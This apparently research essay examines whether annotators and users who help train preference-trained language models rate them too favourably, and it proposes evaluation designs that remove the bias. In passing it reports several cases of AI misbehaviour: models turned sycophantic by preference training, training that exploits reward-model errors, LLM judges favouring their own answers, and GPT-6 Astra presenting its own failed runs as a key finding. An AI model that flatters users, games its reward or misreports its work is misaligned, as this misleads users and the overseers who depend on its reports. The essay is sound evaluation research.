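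Annotators who help train a language model also express preferences, usually with even less chance to see the effects. The study gives a reason not to assume that Chi and Malle's findings about interactive teachers also hold for people who only choose between outputs. It doesn't rule out inflated ratings from people who teach by preference, though, because responsiveness and ease of use are not the same as quality.

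## Whether the bias reaches evaluations of preference-trained models

A person who teaches a robot knows which robot she taught. An annotator choosing between two chat answers may not know which models wrote them, or whether her earlier choices helped to train either one. Involvement could therefore bias people's ratings in an experiment and still have no effect on how companies evaluate preference-trained models. For it to have a harmful effect there, five things must be true:

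1. People who helped to train the model also judge it.
2. They know, or can guess, which outputs come from it.
3. Their involvement shifts their judgment.
4. The evaluation does not cancel the shift.
5. The result affects a decision or the training of a later model.

The least certain of these five questions is whether involvement shifts people's judgment. Experiments in which people corrected, customized or taught systems have found shifts in both directions, and often no shift. The answers to the other four depend on who is rating and how.

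| Setting | Do the same people train and judge? | Do they know which outputs are their model's? | What could cancel a shift? | What depends on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract annotators making blind comparisons | Sometimes | Rarely | Comparing two versions they both helped to train | Which version the company releases, and later training data |
| Users rating a personalized assistant | Yes | Yes | Very little | Product decisions, and training on users' reactions |
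| Developers trying out their own model | Yes | Yes, unless someone hides the names | Benchmarks and outside testers | Whether to release the model |
| Small studies whose participants train and rate | Yes, by design | Often, even in blinded studies | Comparing two systems trained on the same people | Whether other researchers adopt the method |

### What developers disclose about their raters

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the same people trained and judged InstructGPT, an early preference-trained model that OpenAI built from GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers, ranked outputs for the reward model and then carried out the main evaluations. Each contractor supplied about 2.5% of the labels on average, a far larger share than an annotator has in a dataset of a million comparisons. The contractors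 also went through onboarding and could question the researchers in a chat room, so they probably knew what they were helping to build.

More recent reports tend to describe what kind of people gave feedback without making clear whether the same people judged the resulting model. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger over 15 versions. Outside data vendors, user-experience researchers and content specialists chatted with each new version through an internal interface and gave feedback, which was added to the training data along with conversations from the public apps. Before a release, annotators compared the new version with the previous one, using much the same procedure as for collecting training preferences. Meta may have used the same people for both jobs, since they would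 already have known the procedure, but this is a guess. Anthropic's system card also doesn't make clear whether the same people did both.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) recruited 3,603 annotators in five countries through a data-labeling vendor, which paid them between $28 and $90 an hour. It asked them to follow their own opinions instead of a rubric. Doing so could strengthen their sense of ownership if they later learned which model they had helped train, but the average annotator supplied less than 0.03% of the dataset.

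### Contract annotators

In a blind comparison, an annotator sees two answers without the models' names. If she has read thousands of answers from one of the models, she might still recognize its style, but she couldn't tell from the style whether her choices had trained it. Ownership bias is therefore unlikely in this setting, even if the same annotators train and judge the models.

Hiding the models' names is less effective against a taste that a rater acquired while helping to train one of them. If she came to prefer short, cheerful answers, she will still prefer them when she doesn't know which model wrote them.

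Even if blinding does not remove the bias, some comparisons would cancel it. In Meta's pre-launch evaluations, raters preferred each new version to the previous one in only 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons. A small bias could easily produce leads of that size, but annotators who had helped to train the new version had probably helped to train the old one too, so they would have had little reason to favor either. The bias would not cancel in a comparison with another company's model. When Nie and colleagues had raters compare Meta's model with GPT-4o, the Meta model's win rate rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh. If these raters favored a model they had worked on, its true win rates were lower.

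Meta also ran A/B tests, in which it randomly gave some users the new model and others the current one, then compared the two groups' usage over a week. Seven of the eight versions it released after the launch increased engagement. Engagement is different from quality, but these tests don't depend on annotators' opinions. A company that has both kinds of evidence is less likely to release a model just because its annotators are fond of it.

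### The held-out labelers of 2022

Ouyang and colleagues ran two tests that look at first like tests for this bias. For one, they hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors, who supplied none of the training data. These held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the labelers who had trained it. (The training labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in about 85% of comparisons.)

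For the other test, the researchers divided the training labelers into five groups. They trained a reward model on the choices of four groups, used it to predict the choices of the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been left out once. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices of labelers in the groups used for training and 69.6% of the choices of labelers in the group left out. Training labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time.

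The researchers wanted to know whether InstructGPT had learned only the tastes of 40 particular people. A drop of just 2.8 percentage points is good evidence that it hadn't, and that what the reward models learned about one group of labelers mostly applied to the others.

The reward-model test couldn't have detected a bias due to involvement, because the labelers in the fifth group were working on the project too. If all 40 labelers had preferred answers that sounded like the model they were training, the reward model would have learned this preference from four groups and correctly predicted it in the fifth. Its accuracy would have stayed high because a shared bias makes labelers easier to predict.

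The comparison of win rates is more relevant because it includes people who had no part in the training. It counts somewhat against the idea that the training labelers had acquired a strong and unusual taste for InstructGPT's style. But the training labelers had also passed a screening test for sensitivity to harmful content and to the preferences of different groups, and the held-out labelers had not. The screening, the model's better fit to the people who trained it, and their involvement in the training could each have made the groups' win rates differ, so similar rates could result from two of these effects canceling out.

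The comparison also can't show how labelers would have judged the outputs if they had known which were InstructGPT's. If neither group could tell, neither had reason to favor the model as its own. Similarly, if the office worker and her colleague rated sorted email without knowing whose assistant had sorted it, their agreement would be reassuring about the assistant, but it wouldn't show whether she would be more generous if she knew it was hers.

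### Users and their own assistants

Users who rate a personalized assistant know that it is theirs. They usually rate it on a scale or with a thumbs-up, without comparing it to another assistant, so any bias stays in the rating. The company may then use the ratings to decide which features to keep. If involvement does inflate ratings, it is most likely to matter in this setting.

Personalized models also fit their users most closely, and current research mostly measures the effects of fit and ownership together. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people ask a language model for advice every day for five days. They compared a standard model with one that drew on earlier conversations and one that drew on a survey participants had completed beforehand. People who used the personalized models differed in their attitudes and behavior around seeking advice and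 sharing information. This comparison measures the total effect of personalization, which is what a company wants to know before launching it. It can't show how much of the effect would remain if people only believed that a standard model had been personalized for them.

Users don't seem to automatically favor personalized answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people rated 54.6% of personalized responses as no better than generic ones. Even the best models scored only slightly above the neutral point, and personalization made some open models' responses worse. If bias inflated these ratings, it didn't inflate them enough to make personalization look consistently better. But if the raters couldn't tell which responses were personalized, they couldn't have favored them for that reason.

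Language models rated the same responses higher than people did. These models had supplied no preferences and had no assistant of their own, so overrating personalized answers doesn't require a feeling of ownership. A researcher who found that users rated their assistants too highly would therefore need to rule out simpler causes, such as personal details making an answer seem more thoughtful than it is.

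### Developers trying out their own model

Developers usually know which model is theirs when they test it. They often choose the test questions too, so their involvement can affect the result in two ways.

In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all AI experts or other technical workers, about "vibe-testing", which means informally trying a model on one's own prompts. Of these, 82% had done it, most often by trying tasks from their own work or comparing two models' answers side by side, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Most respondents were presumably testing other people's models, but a developer who tries out her own does much the same thing.

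Informal tests can detect real problems that benchmarks miss, but the choice of prompts can determine which model wins. Itzhak and colleagues rewrote standard programming problems to suit different kinds of users, then had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. For a beginner, the win rate in a comparison between GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B rose from 3% on the original problems to 77% on the personalized ones. When the problems were rewritten without being personalized, the win rate was 6%.

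A developer who has spent months on a model knows which questions it handles well, and she is likely to think of those first when she tests it. Even if she judges every answer fairly, she could then report a lead over other models that people with other needs would never see. Hiding the models' names from her wouldn't prevent this. Her result could also be too pessimistic if she mainly tries questions that the model used to get wrong.

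Some researchers hide which model wrote each answer when they test their own work. The small comparison in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* used three non-expert annotators, recruited internally, who saw 150 pairs of answers, anonymized and in random order. Colleagues may well want the new method to succeed, but they can't favor it much if they don't know which answers it produced. The researchers treated the comparison only as a check on their automatic evaluations, so their conclusions depended less on it.

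A developer's opinion matters only if the company acts on it. For example, OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts. Large companies combine developers' impressions with benchmarks, user trials and outside tests, so any bias in those impressions has less effect. A company of three people may have no other evidence to use.

### Studies whose participants train and rate

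In academic papers on personalization, the same people often supply the preferences and judge the result. This makes sense, because nobody else can say whether a model suits them. But the bias could affect their ratings if they could tell which outputs came from the system that had learned from them.

The simplest way to prevent this bias is not to mention the training. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, by Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), 28 volunteers chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The system learned from the first 15 choices. In the last 15, one answer was from GPT-4o and the other was a version of it that the system had adapted to the volunteer. None of the volunteers knew about the switch from training to evaluation, and they picked the personalized answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

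These volunteers had no reason to think their own choices had shaped either answer, so ownership bias is an unlikely explanation. But the result doesn't establish that the answers suited each volunteer individually, because most people might have liked the adapted answers better than the originals. Shenfeld and colleagues could have tested this by showing volunteers answers adapted to someone else.

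Participants in a larger study knew much more about how their choices would be used. Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries*, recruited 960 people online to test a method called UserAlign. For a question such as what to cook for dinner, the system prepared 20 possible answers, and each participant made ten choices between pairs of them. The system then selected the answer it predicted the participant would like best, and the participant compared it with the language model's default answer. The researchers hid which method had selected each answer, but the first page explained that the system would infer participants' preferences, and headings on later pages read "Pairwise Comparisons for Training" and "Pairwise Comparisons for Evaluation".

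Participants might also have recognized the selected answer. UserAlign keeps testing the current favorite against new challengers, so the final selection was often one the participant had already picked, perhaps several times. The default answer wasn't part of this process. A participant could therefore have preferred the selected answer because it suited her, because choosing it had made her like it more, or because she wanted to be consistent.

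When participants followed their own tastes, the selected answer beat the default 85.8% of the time, while a random answer from the same 20 did so 43.8% of the time. The random answer's win rate shows that answers from this collection were not generally better than the default, but it doesn't control for the effect of having chosen an answer before. On a rough conversion, the gap between the two win rates is about 1.1 standard deviations. Choosing had an effect of 0.40 in the controlled studies that Enisman and colleagues combined, so it could explain a good part of UserAlign's advantage but probably not most of it.

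Pădurean and colleagues also asked half of the participants to play a character and choose on that character's behalf. Their choices were less personal, so ownership should have affected them less, yet the selected answer won 89.2% of the time. Results for images were similar, at 90.0% with a character and 82.4% without. This is only weak evidence against ownership bias, because a short description of a character may be easier to satisfy than a real person's taste.

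*FSPO* (2025) matched the length of the answers and the number of viewpoints in them for its human study, which prevented people from simply choosing the fuller answer. But it also told participants, "This is a study about personalization," which could have encouraged them to look for the personalized answer and favor it. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred the personalized response in 62% of comparisons. The two responses appeared in random order, which removes any advantage from appearing first but doesn't stop people from recognizing a response that matches what they like.

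### Participants who returned after two years

The most informative of these studies is *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, the dataset of 1,500 people's preferences. About two years later, 530 of those people returned to judge models trained on their feedback. Each participant talked with four models at once on each of four topics. The first was a small Llama model in its standard form. The second was the same model after further training on everyone's PRISM preferences. The third also learned a separate set of numbers to represent each participant's tastes. The fourth was a Llama model given a written description of the participant, based on her demographic details and in some cases also her earlier choices.

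The models had labels such as "Model A", which changed with every topic, and their positions on the screen were random. Two years had passed and the conversations were new, so participants could not recognize answers they had chosen before. The table shows how often participants preferred each model's first response, and how their ratings of it after the whole conversation compared with their ratings of the standard model.

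| Model | Preferred first response | Rating compared with the standard model (0 to 100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone, plus individual tastes | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | |
| Given a written description | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Kirk and colleagues also asked participants which response felt most personalized. They chose their favorite response in 79.4% of cases, and 71% felt able to tell the models apart. But participants seemed to have trouble identifying which models were personalized, so these results don't show that they saw through the blinding and favored the model adapted to them. They thought the model with the written description was the least personalized, although it was the only one that received personal details in words. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the individually trained model only 1.45 points more likely to be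 personalized than the one trained on everyone.

Participants probably liked a response first and concluded from this that it was personalized. But believing that a model knew them may also have made them like it more, since Koster and colleagues found that people valued shoes more when they wrongly believed they had made them. This would have helped any model that seemed to know them, possibly including the two trained on PRISM, which gave longer and warmer responses than the standard one. Ownership bias can't have contributed much to the small advantage of individual training over training on everyone, because participants could hardly tell these two models apart.

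All 530 participants had supplied some of the training data, so the study can't show whether people who had never taken part in PRISM would have liked the trained models equally well. It was designed to find out which kind of personalization works best, and outside raters would have been little help with that.

### How a small bias could create a false lead

A bias too small for most experiments to detect could still affect an evaluation. Suppose two models are equally good, and raters make 2,000 comparisons between them. Half of the comparisons come from involved raters who helped to train one of the models and know which answers are its own. Their involvement adds 0.3 to its advantage in the Bradley-Terry formula, which expresses preferences as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that one answer wins. They then prefer their own model with a probability of

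$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3}} = 57.4\%$$

The held-out raters are split evenly, so the overall win rate is (57.4% + 50%) / 2 = 53.7%. With 2,000 comparisons, the standard error is about 1.12 percentage points. The false lead of 3.7 points is 3.3 standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand evaluations, so most researchers would conclude that the involved raters' model is better.

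Collecting more comparisons would reduce the random error but not the bias, so it would make people more confident in the wrong conclusion. With only 200 comparisons, the same lead would be about one standard error, too small to take seriously.

The shift of 0.3 is only an illustration, and no study has measured a shift of that size among annotators. It is modest, equal to about 0.17 standard deviations on the same rough conversion as before, and the experiments on correcting systems could not have reliably detected an effect that small.

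The false lead also depends on whether raters can identify their own model. The next table assumes that they always guess which model is theirs, and that a wrong guess affects their choice as much as a right one.

| Correct guesses by involved raters | Their preference for their own model | Overall win rate | Standard errors from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 57.4% | 53.7% | 3.3 |
| 80% | 54.5% | 52.2% | 2.0 |
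| 60% | 51.5% | 50.7% | 0.7 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |

Blinding can remove most of this bias even if it is imperfect. Raters who recognize the style of the model they helped train slightly more often than chance would hardly affect the result.

The shift could also be negative, as it was among people who corrected a face detector. If involvement subtracts 0.3, the involved raters prefer their own model 42.6% of the time. The model's overall win rate falls to 46.3%, and it appears significantly worse than an equally good rival. A model that held-out raters preferred 53.7% of the time would have an overall win rate of 50%, and the company might abandon a real improvement.

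Annotators who give lower ratings after correcting a model's errors may not lower its win rate, because an annotator who has become more critical in general will be equally hard on both answers. The win rate would fall only if she were harder on the model she helped train than on its rival, which could happen if she has learned its typical mistakes and notices them faster.

### From biased ratings to the next model

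Developers train models in repeated rounds, so biased ratings that enter the training data could affect every later version, whereas a biased evaluation leads to one bad decision. No study has traced how ownership bias might spread through this process, so the account that follows is an inference.

Suppose annotators compare answers from their current model with answers from other models and tend to favor their own. The reward model is trained on the text of the answers, without information about who wrote or judged them, so it can learn the bias only through features that distinguish the current model's answers, such as frequent bullet points or a particular way of opening. In the example above, the reward model would score answers with these features about 0.15 too high, the difference in Bradley-Terry scores that produces a 53.7% win rate. Training would then make the features more common.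 The next version would be easier to recognize, so the bias could grow from one round to the next.

A negative bias would probably fade instead. If annotators rated their own model too harshly, the reward model would learn to penalize their model's recognizable traits, including good ones. As these traits disappeared, annotators would find the model harder to identify and have fewer chances to underrate it.

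Kirk and colleagues found that training on people's preferences made models more sycophantic and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rated conversations with these traits higher, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Traits that raters like clearly pass into the model and earn their approval again, but it is unknown whether a preference that comes from ownership would be consistent enough for a reward model to learn.

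The bias would often have no opportunity to affect ratings. Most of the comparisons that trained InstructGPT's reward model were between outputs of models at an earlier stage of training, before any reward model had influenced them. When both answers come from the same model, an annotator can't favor one of them as her own. The risk is greater when the answers come from different models, as they can at Meta, which draws responses from a pool of models. Meta filters out some pairs that differ in length or number of emojis, which removes two of the features that could trigger a bias.

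Users' reactions could carry the bias into training even if users never compare responses. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a model to produce responses that users will mark with a heart. Meta selected training responses partly by predicting whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. Suppose people who have customized their assistants give hearts more readily because they feel the assistant is theirs. This would affect the reward model only if customized assistants wrote differently from other assistants. If they tended to be chattier, for example, the reward model would score chatty responses higher because of the extra hearts, and the next version would be chattier for everyone, including people who had never customized anything.

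Companies can detect errors in a reward model if they have evidence that doesn't depend on it. Meta's reward model scored the twelfth version of the company's model above the previous version on 70.7% of prompts from the public apps, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, users who chatted with the new version engaged 2.9% less deeply. Nie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that training had exploited errors in the reward model, and nothing suggests that ownership was involved. But if a reward model had learned its annotators' attachment to their own work, the first sign might be similar. The new version would score well with the reward model and the annotators, but the public would like it no better than the old one.

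## Evaluation designs that measure or remove the bias

A company that suspects its annotators have become attached to a model they helped train can ask other people to judge it. Those people won't share the attachment, but they can't tell how well a personalized model suits the person it was trained for. The other remedies have drawbacks too. The table uses the four parts of a rating introduced earlier: general quality (Q), personal fit (F), the effect of believing a system is one's own (B) and the effect of having done training work (W). The bias is B + W.

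| Design | What it removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out raters | B and W | Q | Misses F |
| Blind comparison | B, if raters can't recognize their system | Q, F and any taste acquired in training | Small |
| Crossed ratings without labels | Q and W, and B if raters can't recognize their system | F | Many more ratings |
| Ratings before and after, with observers | Opinions people already held | B + W | The first rating may influence the second |
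| Checkable answers | Much of the room for bias | Q | Tells us little about taste |
| Model judges | Human B and W | Q and the judge's own biases | Needs checking against people |

### Held-out raters

Held-out raters have no training work to justify and no system of their own to favor. They suit a general-purpose model, which should work well for people who had no part in training it, and Ouyang and colleagues needed only to hire a second group of labelers. They are a poor choice for a personalized system because they may not know enough about its user to judge it. The office worker's colleague might mark her assistant down for filing messages about a cycling club under work, not knowing that she runs the club for the company.

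*UXBench Pro* (2026) measured how much personal fit an evaluator misses when it can't see the user's profile. Without the profile, the evaluator preferred responses written without it over personalized ones in 62.5% of comparisons. This fell to 54.8% when the evaluator could see the profile. The responses were the same both times, so the uninformed evaluator had overlooked some real personal fit. Personalized responses won much more often for expressive users (62.8% of comparisons) than for silent ones (39.5%).

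Researchers can therefore tell held-out raters what the user wants. In *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026), three volunteers read a stated preference and picked which of two anonymous outputs fit it better. This works when a sentence or two can express the preference. But Kirk and colleagues suggest that their individually trained model had learned preferences that people can't put into words, and a written description wouldn't convey those to a held-out rater.

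### Blind comparison

Hiding the systems' names and randomizing the order of the answers takes little effort, but it prevents ownership bias only if raters can't recognize their own system. They can often recognize it by its style. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows that a determined user could identify the models behind anonymous answers on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on models' answers. An annotator usually isn't trying to identify her model, but she may recognize it anyway if she has read thousands of its answers.

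In *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a single annotator supplied preferences for two image-captioning models, following a description of a picture book for one and a magazine editor for the other. The annotator then compared their captions without seeing which model had written them. The picture-book model won 89 comparisons and lost 5 when judged for a picture book, and the magazine model won 93 and lost 3 when judged for a magazine. Hiding the names may have achieved little, because captions in such different styles were probably easy to tell apart. But the annotator had trained both models, so ownership gave no reason to favor either one. Neither precaution removes the influence of the annotator's knowing the research hypothesis.

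Researchers could make systems harder to recognize by matching the length of answers or removing their formatting, but this might also remove something useful, such as numbered steps in a recipe. It is safer to leave the answers unchanged, ask raters afterwards which system they think is theirs, and report how often they were right. Excluding everyone who guessed correctly would be a mistake, because people may guess that the answers they like best came from their own system, and the exclusion would then remove many of the highest ratings.

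### Crossed ratings without labels

In a crossed design, each person who trained a system rates her own and several trained by others, without knowing which is hers. Her strictness and the effects of her training work apply to all her ratings, so they cancel out when those ratings are compared. People who didn't train a system also rate it, which cancels out differences in general quality and leaves personal fit, or how well each system suits the person who trained it.

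Researchers can measure the bias, B, indirectly by having one group of trainers rate the systems without labels and another group rate them with truthful labels. In the invented example of the writing assistants, people who knew whose assistant was whose rated their own 1.1 points higher. If the gap were 0.7 points without labels, B would be the remaining 0.4. Unlike swapped labels, this method doesn't require misleading anyone, but it would underestimate B if some people recognized their own assistant without a label.

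*Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used a crossed design in which seven people played a collaborative game with agents they had trained and with agents other people had trained. It measured fit by game scores, not opinions. With one of the other agents, three players did significantly worse than with their own, while three did better. Players generally scored higher with agents that behaved more like their own. If the players had also rated the agents, researchers could have checked whether they rated their own higher than the scores justified.

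In a larger example, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) used language models as the raters. Eight models each answered 620 medical questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order. For each answer, the researchers subtracted the rank its own author gave it from the average rank the other seven judges gave it. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at about 4.7 on average, while Sol ranked them at about 1.7, a difference of nearly three places.

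Their results also show why scores can mislead. GPT-5.6 Terra was a strict marker. It scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their competitors. A strict human trainer could seem unbiased for the same reason, so researchers should compare the score she gives her own system with the scores she gives other systems.

The main drawback is the number of ratings required. If 20 people each rate all 20 systems, the study needs 400 sets of ratings instead of 20. Having each person rate her own system and three others would reduce this to 80.

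### Ratings before and after involvement

If people who liked a system from the start also spend longer training it, their later ratings will be high even if the work had no effect. Researchers can check for this by saving a set of outputs and having people rate the same set before and after training. They also need yoked observers who rate it twice, because opinions can change just from seeing more outputs. The estimate of the bias is the trainers' change minus the observers' change:

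$$(R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})_{\text{trainers}} - (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})_{\text{observers}}$$

If trainers' ratings rise from 5.0 to 5.6 and observers' from 5.0 to 5.2, involvement added 0.4 points. Adjusting for people's first ratings also makes the estimate more precise. If their first and second ratings correlate at 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves the number of people a study needs.

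First ratings are often rough, however. In the experiment by Kirk and colleagues, the model that participants rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of cases, although both answers were about the same conversations. Asking for an early rating may also prevent the bias researchers want to measure, because if self-perception theory is right, a questionnaire could make people form a firm opinion before they start work. Asking only half the participants for a first rating would show whether this happens.

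Ratings can also change after training ends. In *Effectiveness of an Over-the-Counter Self-fitting Hearing Aid*, people who had adjusted their own hearing aids scored them higher after two weeks (30.3 points) than people whose aids an audiologist had adjusted (28.4 points). After six weeks, there was no significant difference. The two groups' aids may have had different settings, so ownership bias isn't the only possible explanation. Still, a study that ended after two weeks would have reached a different conclusion.

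### Checkable answers and behavior

People are less able to favor a system when their judgment can be checked against a right answer. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected an agent that moved around a grid, collecting colored balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the program used the corrections so far to choose a new version from a set of ready-made agents. Most participants saw the old and new versions side by side and chose which to keep. The researchers knew how both versions scored on 18 test boards, so they could tell whether each choice was right.

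Participants tended to assume that their feedback had helped, even though the researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse. They judged updates more accurately after watching both versions of the agent play on a board where the two scores differed most. At the end, participants chose whether to play a game themselves or let the agent play it, and the result determined their bonus, so overrating the agent could cost them money. But everyone had given corrections, so involvement may not have caused the optimism, and yoked observers who watched the same updates without giving corrections might have been just as optimistic.

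Many tasks for language models have no single correct answer, but a detailed list of requirements can still limit the influence of a grader's general impression. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave models some of its own work and graded them by the criteria it applies to employees. In one task, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, which left 22% of its test runs without an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding. A grader who already admired the model might overlook this mistake in a well-written report, but would find it harder to overlook when checking whether the experiment had been set up properly.

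Epoch later tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard for employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's capabilities index. This kind of grading takes more work than most benchmarks, and writing the criteria also involves judgment. A developer who knows her model's strengths could choose criteria that favor it, so someone else should write them, preferably before seeing any outputs.

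Behavior is harder to interpret than a checkable answer. Kirk and colleagues recorded which model participants wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. These measures matched participants' stated favorite in only about 30% to 39% of cases, compared with about 25% by chance. A person may write more to a model because she likes it or because it keeps misunderstanding her. Reliance is also hard to interpret, because someone who trained a system may know when to trust it. The clearest sign of bias would be if she accepted its wrong answers more often than an observer did.

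Questions about specific experiences may also be less open to bias than requests for an overall verdict. *Would a comprehensive hearing aid fitting process lead to placebo effects* compared a thorough fitting process with a simple one that led to identical settings. Participants' reported outcomes did not differ between the two, but over 70% believed the processes had produced different results.

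### How many raters a study needs

In the earlier example of two equally good models, a Bradley-Terry shift of 0.3 led involved raters to prefer their own model 57.4% of the time, while held-out raters were evenly split. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, each group must make

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} \approx 700$$

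independent comparisons, where p₁ is 0.574 and p₂ is 0.5.

Comparisons by the same person aren't independent, because someone who likes short answers will tend to favor the same model each time. If each rater makes m comparisons with a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of comparisons grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 comparisons per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95.

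| Comparisons per rater | Comparisons per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 700 |
| 20 | about 1,370 | about 68 |
| 100 | about 4,170 | about 42 |
| 500 | about 18,170 | about 36 |

Adding more comparisons per rater soon stops helping, because the study needs at least 35 raters per group (700 × 0.05) however many comparisons each one makes. Detecting a shift half as large would require about four times as many raters. If the model suits the involved raters better, part of the difference will come from personal fit, whatever the sample size. Separating this fit from bias requires a design such as a sham update or swapped labels.

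Human evaluations are often much smaller. The volunteers in *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* judged 96 single answers and 100 tutoring conversations, and the new method won about 56% of each. Based on the published counts, either true win rate could plausibly be from about 47% to 65%. Ansari and colleagues calculated that they needed only about 114 observations, but that was to detect a win rate of 65% compared with a fixed 50% instead of a second group.

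The margin of error should also reflect the choice of raters. In *AutoDesign* (2026), 11 volunteer reviewers compared research posters from four systems without knowing which system had made each one. The researchers calculated margins of error by repeatedly drawing random samples of both the papers and the reviewers, so a result that depended on one or two unusual reviewers would have a wide margin.

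### Replacing people with model judges

Using a language model as the judge costs little and removes human effort and ownership from the ratings. But models tend to rate their own outputs more favorably. In the experiment by Ansari and colleagues, all eight judges did so, ranking their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26).

A model's win rate in its own rankings is a poor measure of this bias. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of their competitors, but the other judges usually put them near the top too. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its answers above only 18.8% of their competitors, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

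Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced their self-preference by only 0.09 places, so hiding names offers little protection. Labels had a much larger effect in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), where Gemini's preference for texts labeled as Claude's rose from 11% to 51% when the labels changed. That study used older models and included false labels, which may explain the difference.

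Some apparent self-preference arises because a model that gets a question wrong often can't recognize the right answer when judging, so it may choose its own wrong answer without favoring itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answers with wrong answers from other models. Across reproductions of four well-known studies, judges' uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares the judge's scores for its own answers with reference scores that stand in for their true quality.

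Ansari and colleagues did neither, and their physician review is still incomplete, so shared errors may account for some of the 1.22 places. Either way, a hospital that used one of the candidate models to pick the winner could end up with the wrong model.

Model judges are also better at predicting what people like on average than what one person likes. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their participants and rank the same conversations. Its overall scores for the four models correlated with the human scores at 0.99, although it swapped the top two models, which were close. But it identified a participant's favorite only 40.1% of the time, and it ranked the model shown first as the best more than twice as often as the one shown last. Model judges may also distinguish between answers that people find equally helpful. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), people were neutral about which answer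 was more helpful in 31% of cases, while four model judges were neutral in 4% or fewer. The models were neutral in 11% to 15% of cases when given examples of a person's earlier judgments.

A model that supplied AI feedback during training is a particularly bad judge of the trained model, which has learned to produce answers that the feedback model rates highly. Effort justification does not apply to the feedback model, but its scores will still tend to be higher than an outsider's. Developers should use several judges from model families that supplied neither the feedback nor the answers, and check a sample of the judges' decisions against people's.

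### What evaluation reports should disclose

Readers can't judge whether involvement might have affected a result unless they know who the raters were. An evaluation report should state:

- how many raters gave feedback that trained the system, and what share of the feedback they supplied
- how the developers selected the raters
- what the raters knew about the systems and the purpose of the study
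- whether the names were hidden, and how often raters could identify their own system
- how many comparisons each rater made, and how the analysis handled ties and repeated ratings by one person
- separate results for involved and held-out raters
- for model judges, whether the judge or a related model wrote any of the answers or supplied training feedback

Annotator selection can produce agreement that looks like independent approval. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI chose InstructGPT's annotators partly by how closely their judgments matched the researchers', with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. Such annotators may like a model because they share its developers' taste, even if they feel no ownership of it. *The Missing Coefficients* usefully discloses that its one annotator knew the hypothesis and that the study does not show how other users would respond.

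### A direct experiment

To test for the bias in people's ratings of a preference-trained language model, researchers could train a separate copy of a small model for each participant. Each person would be randomly assigned to make 40 or 400 choices between pairs of answers. The researchers would tell everyone that they would train on a random sample of each person's choices, and they would use 40 from each. The people who made 400 choices would have done ten times the work without getting a copy trained on more data. Everyone would also see a few examples of how their copy had changed, so that they could see their work had succeeded.

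Each participant would next compare new answers from her own copy and from someone else's. Half would see truthful labels identifying their own copy, and half would see no labels. Personal fit should be the same in both halves, so if people with labels chose their own copy more often, the labels would be the reason. If people without labels chose their own copy 60% of the time because it suited them, a bias of 0.3 would raise this to about 67% among people with labels. With 20 comparisons each and the same correlation as before, detecting that difference would take about 73 people in each half.

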